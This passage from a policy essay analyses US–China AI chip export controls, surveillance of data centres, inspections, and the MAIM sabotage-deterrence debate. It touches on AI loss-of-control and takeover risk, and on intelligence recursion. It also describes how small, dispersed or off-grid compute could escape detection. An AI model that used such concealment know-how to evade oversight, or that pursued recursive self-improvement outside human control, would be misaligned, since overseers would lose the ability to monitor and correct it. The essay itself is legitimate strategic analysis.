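Exporters probably lose far more than the agency spends. The nearest figure comes from Epoch AI, which reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. That figure indicates how much trade the requirement interrupted, but it probably overstates the lasting loss. Demand for AI computing appears to be growing much faster than supply (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so Nvidia can sell to others much of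 what it cannot sell to China. Beijing also restricted H20 imports after Washington agreed to license the sales, and American policy does not explain the sales lost after that.

### Rare earths and the truce

China also restricts exports. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for semiconductors and military equipment. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new American chip restrictions (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). In April 2025, after Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements. It refines 91% of the rare earths used in magnets (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026), and motors, missiles and many other products depend on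 these magnets.

Beijing greatly widened these controls in October 2025, adding certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the October measures for a year, along with its minerals ban. The United States cut tariffs and suspended a new rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says the Chinese controls "helped pressure Washington to back down".

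It is less certain that they also loosened the chip controls. The United States relaxed its controls on the H20 three months after the first rare-earth restrictions, and on the H200 soon after the Busan meeting, so the timing fits. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been campaigning against strict controls, and the administration had commercial reasons to listen to him. The rare-earth restrictions of April 2025 were a response to tariffs, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole cost of the dispute to AI policy.

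Around the Washington summit in September, the two governments extended the main truce by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, as Scott Bessent announced. They also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and Mint reported both decisions. China's suspension of its minerals ban runs until 27 January 2027. Exporters still need Chinese licences, and the prohibition on sales to American military users remains in force.

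Both governments have already strained the arrangement. Days before the November summit in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Later that month, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The arrangement's expiry dates are two months apart, so either side can soon ask for more.

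This cost is hard to express in dollars because part of what China gained was influence over American policy. It also depends on the target. A small country with no critical exports could not have imposed it, but China can raise it whenever it chooses, at some cost to its own exporters.

### Why the controls need other countries

Foreign companies make most of the products the United States wants to keep from rival AI programs. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, South Korean firms lead in advanced memory, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The United States claims legal authority over many foreign products that contain or depend on American technology, but the Dutch or South Korean government can enforce a rule at factories in its own country far more easily than Washington can.

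Countries that buy the chips matter just as much, because they can pass them on. BIS's November 2026 rule covers any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to such a site, and they must keep records of its customers and those customers' owners. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if their owner later rents them to a company from a restricted country.

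The same rule requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. About 40 other countries already faced this requirement, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In reviewing applications, BIS will consider how well the destination enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. The Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, as Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports.

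The United States is thus offering these governments chips in return for help, and threatening their trade if they refuse. Malaysia has said that it will make its data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. It may want the chips, fear the penalties, or have its own reasons to know what is in its data centres. A few dozen American officers abroad could not do this monitoring without local officials. A policy that does not need China's consent still depends on many other governments going along with it, and some of them trade more with China than with the United States. Iraq's neighbours were in a similar position in the 1990s, and their illegal trade helped to weaken the sanctions.

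### How much delay the controls have bought

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It finds that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight models*).

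These figures measure the gap between open and closed models, which is only a rough guide to China's lag. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, but some American companies release open models too, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. The gap may also be larger than the tests show. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

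Even a perfect measure of China's lag would not show the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how far behind China would have been without them. American companies might have led by four months anyway, or Chinese companies with unlimited chips might have caught up, in which case the controls account for the whole gap. Chinese developers have also trained on Nvidia chips that they bought legally, rented or got from smugglers, so their models reflect partial restrictions rather than a complete cutoff.

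Followers can also learn from the leader, by reading published research to see which methods work and by training their own models on the answers of better ones. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI did, though it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. A country with much less compute can therefore have a best model that is only a short time behind. The shortage may have a greater effect on how many copies of a model the country can run, which matters if those copies are doing research or military work.

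The controls act most directly on compute, where the gap is wide. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years. Some of the compute gap would exist without the controls, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and would presumably have bought fewer chips anyway. The evidence supports a substantial effect on Chinese chipmaking, but the effect on Chinese models is unknown, perhaps a delay of months.

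### Buying time or building a competitor

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire argues for keeping the controls because Huawei cannot replace the chips that Washington withholds, so each one is compute that China goes without. Epoch AI's projections support him. If Huawei relied on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply of memory that year, its output would reach only about 11%. Controls are also far less dangerous than sabotage or strikes and, unlike the destruction of a data centre, can be reversed in return for concessions.

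Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* draws a different conclusion from McGuire's findings, suggesting that the case for controls weakens if Huawei cannot catch up. But the controls are one reason Huawei is behind, and removing them because they have worked would help it recover. The article's conclusion would follow if Huawei were far behind for unrelated reasons.

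Critics have a stronger argument, which is that export controls push China to replace American chips with its own. A Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's, whose software is less mature. Without Nvidia chips, the company has to help Huawei find the faults, and its purchases fund Huawei's next generation of chips. Once Chinese engineers know how to make competitive chips, the United States will have lost both the customers and its leverage. Beijing's decision to restrict imports of Nvidia's H20 suggests that it values a domestic chip industry enough to give up foreign chips for it. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028.

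The argument applies much better to chips than to tools, because withholding chips creates demand for Huawei's products, while withholding tools limits how many it can make. Memory supply currently limits Huawei's output, so additional customers cannot raise it much. Selling China some chips while denying it the tools would slow substitution but would also give it more compute now. Current American policy is close to this combination. Whether it is wise depends on when the leading state expects compute to matter most. A government that expects a decisive period within three years has good reason to withhold both. One that expects a contest of twenty years should worry more about the industry it may be creating, because it will need another form of suppression once that industry no longer depends on imports.

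### Sanctions as a substitute for preventive war

These measurements leave out another possible benefit. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe 2017) argues that sanctions can prevent wars by slowing a shift in power. The commitment problem can drive a declining state to attack while it is still ahead, but if sanctions slow its rival's growth enough, the declining state can safely wait.

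In a simplified example with invented numbers, two states divide something worth 100 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period would take all of it in both. The leading state has a 70% chance of winning such a war and would lose 10 by fighting, so it expects 130 from attacking now. If it waits, it can get at most 100 in the first period. In the second, the rival will concede no more than the leading state could then expect from a war.

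Suppose the rival's program would cut the leading state's chance of winning a later war to 20%. That war would then be worth only 10 to the leading state, so waiting is worth at most 110, and the leading state attacks. If sanctions mean the chance falls only to 50%, a later war is worth 40 and waiting is worth up to 140. Even if the sanctions cost the leading state 5, it can do better by waiting than by fighting.

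Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* reports the model's main qualification, that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war but weak or overly destructive ones can raise it. The example suggests how. If sanctions only raise the leading state's later chance of winning from 20% to 22%, waiting is worth at most 107 to it, less than without sanctions. Very harsh sanctions can instead lead the rival to fight. The rival expects 50 from fighting at once. With the moderate sanctions, it could get up to 65 from a peaceful division that the leading state would accept, but if the sanctions themselves reduce that by more than 15, it would rather fight before they take effect. Historians often explain Japan's 1941 attack on the United States similarly, as a response to an oil embargo that was about to cripple its forces.

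McCormack and Pascoe also point out that a state may use sanctions to preserve the existing balance of power. Sanctions that win no concession may therefore still have worked, although people usually judge them by whether the target gives in. American chip controls have not persuaded China to limit its AI program, but on this view they could still succeed by preserving that balance.

The argument applies to AI only if two things are true, and nobody has established either. The controls must slow the growth of the rival's military power, which a delay of a few months in its best AI models may not do. There must also be a real prospect that the leading state would otherwise attack, and American policy towards China today shows little sign of one. If such a prospect did arise, the argument would support slowing China's program rather than trying to cripple it. A complete cut-off of chips, tools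 and rented computing could convince Beijing that its position would only get worse, and give it a reason to act while it still could.

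## Surveillance and the falling cost of building advanced AI

Export controls work at the border, where there are shipping records and a limited number of suppliers. Chips are much harder to track after they cross the border. A leading state that wants to do more than slow a rival program must first find the program, then keep track of it as the equipment it needs gets smaller.

### What an outsider can see

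Large data centres are the easiest part of a program to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how to recognise them by their big flat-roofed halls, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Construction takes months, and successive images show its progress. At sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images were inconsistent with some of what companies had announced.

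Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million, a little more than the 2026 budget of the American export enforcement unit. A government that used its own satellites and searched only near roads and power lines would pay far less.

Images show much less about what happens indoors. Analysts have to estimate the number and type of chips from the cooling and power supply, and a hall used to train a new system looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry updated in September 2026, estimates one Nebraska site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents but marks its identification of the user as speculative, even though analysts in the United States can also read regulatory filings.

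Advanced AI chips are easier to trace to their owners than to a location. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. A search for the largest sites located buildings that hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smugglers probably took some of those to China.

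Research is even harder to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Researchers are easier to track than their experiments. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for an intelligence service to notice when some of them change jobs or stop publishing. Tracking people will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because anyone can copy a program and run it elsewhere.

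### The observability problem

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers could deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) accepts much of their reasoning but argues that neither the United States nor China can observe the other well enough for such a threat to work reliably.

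Chips and data centres may be poor measures of a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had built with much less infrastructure than American companies were using. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to confirm it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can itself raise tensions, because an agent checking a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods.

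Both false alarms and missed threats could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a new type of model and do nothing. Fear of a sudden breakthrough gives a government reason to act on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, has reason to strike first.

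Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated some of these objections. They wanted states to develop ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and to monitor scientists' work as well as their employers' purchases. They thought that espionage against AI projects would be relatively easy, and that AI-assisted verification could help once development needed fewer computers. AI Frontiers replies that the verification tools do not exist yet and may come too late. It also says American laboratories are much easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, so the country that is ahead in AI may know less about its rival than its rival knows about it.

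DeepSeek is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears, because R1 came close to o1, a model that OpenAI had already released. The episode shows that observers can misjudge how fast a follower will catch up, but it does not show that a small hidden program can overtake everyone.

Deterrence can also work when observation is imperfect. In Coe's model, even a moderate chance of detection deters a state that has much to lose by getting caught. The same chance might not deter a state that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance, because the gain could exceed any loss its rival can threaten.

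### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of k every year, it will fall a hundredfold in log 100 ÷ log k years, but estimates of k vary widely.

The standard figure, threefold a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale, and its main method gives sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these and other estimates and gives tenfold as its own best guess.

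The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher took models released between 2023 and 2025 and, for each level of capability, picked out those that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He fitted a line for each level and averaged the slopes, using weights he chose by judgement, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell sixtyfold per year. The median slope was sixteenfold, and Scher expected about twentyfold over the following year.

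| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range given | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2× to 50× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | none | 1.1 years |

The wide ranges reflect poor data. Companies seldom publish how much compute they used, and popular tests soon become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Epoch AI mentions one line, fitted to a handful of models, that implies a 30,000-fold fall each year. The author concedes that one of his papers treated all laboratories as equally efficient, which could have made its estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high. Developers who tune their models to the tests add to the apparent progress.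 A severalfold fall each year seems likely, but the data are too poor to justify planning around 60 or any other single number.

Some of the fall in cost also depends on other people's spending. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the usual estimates count only the compute used to train the small model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of its training compute. A rival can save money this way only if somebody has built the larger model and let others use it. So if a leading state suppresses rival programs while its own companies sell access to their best systems, those sales help make the rival programs cheaper.

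### More places to watch

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts (MW), according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If training a dangerous system takes such a cluster today, a hundredfold fall in the compute required would let someone train it in the same time with 1,000 H100s, which draw little more than 1 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. A site of that size needs an array of cooling towers that looks out of place beside a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a shipping container. Their estimate is based partly on an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all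 four of the smaller ones. This is a single estimate from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

On these figures, a program that now needs 100,000 H100s would reach the limit of easy detection once the computing it needs fell tenfold. That would take about two years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or seven months if it fell sixtyfold a year. Better chips shorten the time further, because the computing they do per watt has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly fall in computing needs, this cuts the power needed for a fixed capability 4.8-fold a year. A hundredfold drop in power then takes 2.9 years instead of 4.2.

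A government can hide larger sites. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s, and a program with a supply like that would not show up in public grid records. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The number of possible sites rises as their size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold would multiply the number of sites to watch by roughly 8 to 90. Those figures cover only buildings identified as data centres, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a cluster of 100 H100s. Smaller clusters also have a wider range of possible owners, since only rich companies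 and governments can assemble 100,000 of these chips, while a university or a small firm could buy a hundred.

If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, the number of sites grows by at least 60% a year. Surveillance costs should grow more slowly, because AI can sort through images and electricity records more cheaply than human analysts can. But in the earlier example, the total cost of suppression had no limit once its yearly cost grew by 5% a year. Even if surveillance costs grew only a tenth as fast as the number of sites, they would rise by at least 6% a year, and if that growth continued, the total would have no limit.

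American export policy already covers foreign data centres too small for satellites to pick out, since the November 2026 rule applies starting at about 750 H100s.

### Whether the most capable systems stay visible

The largest developers can also use the same savings to build more capable systems. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of capability, from a "performance effect", which lets every developer reach a higher level with the resources it has. In its model, the largest investor reaches each new capability first and has advanced further by the time smaller developers reach it. If so, a leading state that worries only about its most capable rival could continue to monitor only a few very large clusters.

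Experiments suggest that better methods help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes a study that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP of compute and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If large runs do benefit most, small developers gain less than the average rate of progress suggests. However, the experiments used no more than 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolated from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones. A secret program trying to match the best systems will therefore have to test its ideas in larger experiments, on equipment that is easier to detect.

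How much this should reassure a government depends on what it fears. In a military competition, the strongest system matters most, and that system will probably need a large cluster for some time. But if the government fears that someone will use AI to design a pathogen, or will lose control of a sufficiently capable system, that system is just as dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere. Large clusters may also stop requiring large buildings. Engineers are improving methods for training one model across distant sites with slow connections, and a state that mastered these methods could spread a leading program across many ordinary-looking sites.

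### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a leading state is watching 1,000 facilities, one of which is breaking the rules. Its detection method raises an alarm for 95% of violators and 2% of innocent sites. On average it will produce 0.95 true alarms and about 20 false ones (2% of 999), so only about one alarm in 22 is real.

Although the method is good, even a small error rate would make most alarms false, because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones. With 1,000 sites and one violator, an alarm raises the chance that a particular site is the violator from 0.1% to about 4.5%. If no site were breaking the rules, analysts would still have 20 alarms to explain. With 10,000 sites and one violator, only about one alarm in 210 would be real.

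A state that bombed every flagged site would hit about 20 innocent sites for each guilty one, and would still have a 5% chance of missing the violator. If it demanded stronger evidence and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, about half the alarms would be real, but a stricter test usually also misses more violators.

It could instead run a second test on the sites that failed the first. If that test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 70% of the sites that fail both will be real violations, and the chance of catching the violator falls only to 90%. But it is hard to find two tests whose errors are unrelated. A cryptocurrency mine has heavy cooling and a constant demand for power, so it may look suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records. A human source inside the building is more likely to establish what the site is used for, but recruiting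 one is slow, expensive and dangerous.

### What declared sites and inspections add

Now suppose the rival government has agreed to declare its data centres and admit inspectors. It declares 950 of the 1,000 sites, the inspectors confirm that these follow the rules, and the violator is among the other 50. The same detection method now gives one false alarm on average instead of 20, and about half of all alarms are real.

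Inspectors can then visit the suspicious sites, as draft treaties such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provide when a building uses an unusual amount of power. If the owner is innocent and lets them in, the false alarm takes up only a day. If a government has promised access, its refusal gives other states a reason for suspicion. Without that promise, it would probably turn inspectors away whether or not it had anything to hide.

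Cooperation also makes small clusters easier to find, and these are the hardest to detect from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip could still work if developers divided their work among many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they need to search for hidden chips only once, among those that existed when the agreement began. Without an agreement, the leading state would have to keep searching. With Taiwan's help, it could track chips made there without China's consent, but it would need that consent to put inspectors in Chinese factories.

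The example optimistically assumes that inspectors clear the declared sites correctly. A rival could run a forbidden program inside a declared building, disguised as permitted work. It might also refuse inspectors the access they need, because of the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. Even when countries have rights of access, they may not use them. According to Scher, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, but none has ever done so.

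Consent is therefore worth most to the leading state when it brings real access. In the example, access reduces the list of suspicious sites from about 21 to 2. To do the same by spying, the leading state would have to investigate 21 buildings in a hostile country and start again whenever new ones appeared.

### What it would cost to watch everyone

If the compute requirement fell far enough, anyone with ordinary equipment might be able to build a dangerous system, and there would be no short list of sites to watch. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what could protect civilisation if some discovery made mass destruction easy, and describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could send the police.

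He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which was slightly more than 1% of world output at market exchange rates and less than 1% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. That yearly cost would be more than 70 times what Davis and colleagues estimated for containing Iraq, without adjusting for inflation. If the danger never went away, the present value of this spending at a 2% discount rate would be about $54 trillion.

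The $140 is an assumption about future prices, based on the falling cost of cameras, data storage and computing. Bostrom thinks that at this price the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, if it worked as intended.

Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy. With one plotter per million and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the system would flag 100 innocent people for each plotter. He expects the public would support imprisoning people at that ratio if terrorists had already destroyed several cities.

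He acknowledges that the system could cause political harm but deliberately leaves this out of his analysis and cost estimate. A despotic government could use the system to prevent any rebellion, and a majority could use it to persecute people with unpopular beliefs. People who knew the authorities were recording everything might stop saying or trying anything unusual. If every country came under one authority, a single bad government could do lasting harm everywhere, with no rival political system left as an example of a better way.

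The $140 also leaves out the cost of getting governments to take part. Bostrom argues that some dangers would make it unacceptable for even one state to stay out, including one that refused because it valued its citizens' privacy. A leading state can photograph a rival's territory without permission, but it can fit tags on the rival's citizens only with their government's consent or by occupying the country.

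## Sabotage and strikes against AI programs

If export controls only slow a rival AI program, the leading state can still attack it. Few such attacks are publicly known, so writers on the subject rely on theory, war games and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. The rival might be able to use the system to dominate every other country, or it might lose control of the system, which might then destroy them all. Other states would fear for their survival in either case, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A government that expects this has less reason to seek sole control. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

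The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But MAD depends on retaliation, whereas a state practising MAIM would act first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear program. It calls this pre-emption, though a strike on an unfinished system is usually a preventive attack in the sense used here.

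The possible measures form an escalation ladder. Covert sabotage of a project is near the bottom, followed by open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and then hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder measures gives the other government a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is believable because advanced AI is currently easy to disrupt. Training needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, most companies guard their secrets poorly, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

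Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve this vulnerability. They recommend that governments discuss which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. They hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can replace threats with a verifiable agreement, but do not expect it to last for decades.

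MAIM would limit the leading state as well as its rivals, because the threat of sabotage is mutual. The leading state has the most to fear, since the project closest to completion is usually its own. Most discussions of MAIM imagine China attacking American data centres and the United States deciding whether to slow down. A leading state that wanted to attack rival programs while continuing its own would have to find a way to escape the same threat.

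### The price of a threat and the price of a campaign

A deterrent threat works best if nobody has to carry it out. The state making it pays for intelligence and for forces that could attack, but not for attacks. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the state has to attack, then attack again whenever the rival rebuilds.

In the earlier example, suppression costing 100 a year had a present value of 2,000. Suppose a campaign of sabotage costs the same, and keeping the means of attack ready costs 20 a year. If the threat always works, it costs 400 in total. If there is a 5% chance each year that the rival will defy it and trigger the campaign, the formula for an agreement that may collapse gives a total of 1,200. At 20% a year, the total is 1,680. Most of the saving therefore depends on the rival believing the threat.

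MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) suggests that defiance may be common. In tabletop exercises, players representing the American and Chinese governments have often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the projects but deterred neither side from continuing them. The essay's author had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development. There were only a few games, however, and the players were not risking a real war.

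Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. Threats tied to the riskiest methods may lead a rival to choose safer ones. To protect its project, a rival has to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research. If it ignores repeated warnings, other states learn that it is determined to dominate them. These would be real benefits, but to get them a state would have to budget for a campaign of slowing and testing its rival for years.

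### Deciding when to attack

Both governments need some idea of what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, meaning that a large number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. They consider this the most plausible route to dominance, because a small lead could grow very quickly once recursion began.

MIRI names seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern this trigger, or red line. The rival must have to cross the line before reaching what others fear, others must be able to see it cross, and they must be able to explain in advance where the line is. MIRI doubts that recursion meets these conditions. AI systems can take over research gradually, so a government could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model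 will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after training. A foreign intelligence service would know even less. Once recursion was obvious, there might be little time left to stop it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. They think MAIM lacks four features that made nuclear deterrence effective: a clear red line, visible warning when someone crosses it, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means to respond would survive, whether a response would work, and whether a state can keep control of the technology.

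Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these points apply only to retaliation, because a state that intends to stop a project does not have to wait for an attack and then prove who launched it. They also argue that an imprecise threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

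The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas a laboratory can automate slightly more of its research without any comparable event for other governments to react to. Vagueness about what each side will tolerate may still make a government cautious, but it also makes those limits easier to misjudge.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs AI progress fast enough to give someone a decisive advantage but slow enough for rivals to notice and react. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Michael Mazarr of RAND expects something slower still. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*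 argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. In that case, no single advance would threaten to make one state dominant or give rivals an obvious reason to attack.

States would also need to know how far a rival's program had progressed, which is the observability problem again. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI finds this circular because a state would need inspections to detect the violation it was threatening to punish. A state could instead threaten targets unrelated to the suspected project unless inspectors were admitted, but MIRI expects states to resist such blackmail.

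### Whether attacks would stop a program

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in an earlier essay that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, stress that the largest AI projects are concentrated and exposed. The two claims concern different tasks. Disabling one training site might delay a country's best system by months. Preventing the country from building such a system at all would mean dealing with its other data centres, chip supply and researchers.

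MIRI expects that sabotage would usually delay AI programs. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version, move the work elsewhere or buy new equipment. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI equipment is more varied than those centrifuges, and many companies operate it.

The RAND essay also objected that a state that halts its program under threat loses the program, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

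Suppose a finished system would be worth 1,000 to a rival government, which must invest another 100 to build it. If the government would lose only that investment in a successful attack, it should stop only if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above 90%. If it values the system at 10,000, because it expects lasting dominance, the threshold is 99%. If a successful attack also brought a punishment of 400, such as damage to the government's ports or power stations, the threshold would fall to 64% for the system worth 1,000, but only to 95% for the one worth 10,000.

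Deterrence by denial convinces a government that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that it will suffer. MIRI notes that strategists usually consider denial more stable. Since sabotage may not be reliable enough for denial, MIRI expects a state that wants to deter a determined rival to turn to punishment, with a much greater risk of war. Even so, leaders do not simply maximise expected value. A cautious government might abandon an expensive project that had a 60% chance of being destroyed, even if the expected value favoured going ahead, and MIRI accepts that such caution could help deterrence.

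### How hardening and dispersal raise the cost

The target can also make attacks less effective. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller describes three kinds of measures a government can take to avert an attack: protecting and concealing its facilities, threatening to retaliate, and offering reassurance and rewards that make the status quo more attractive than attacking.

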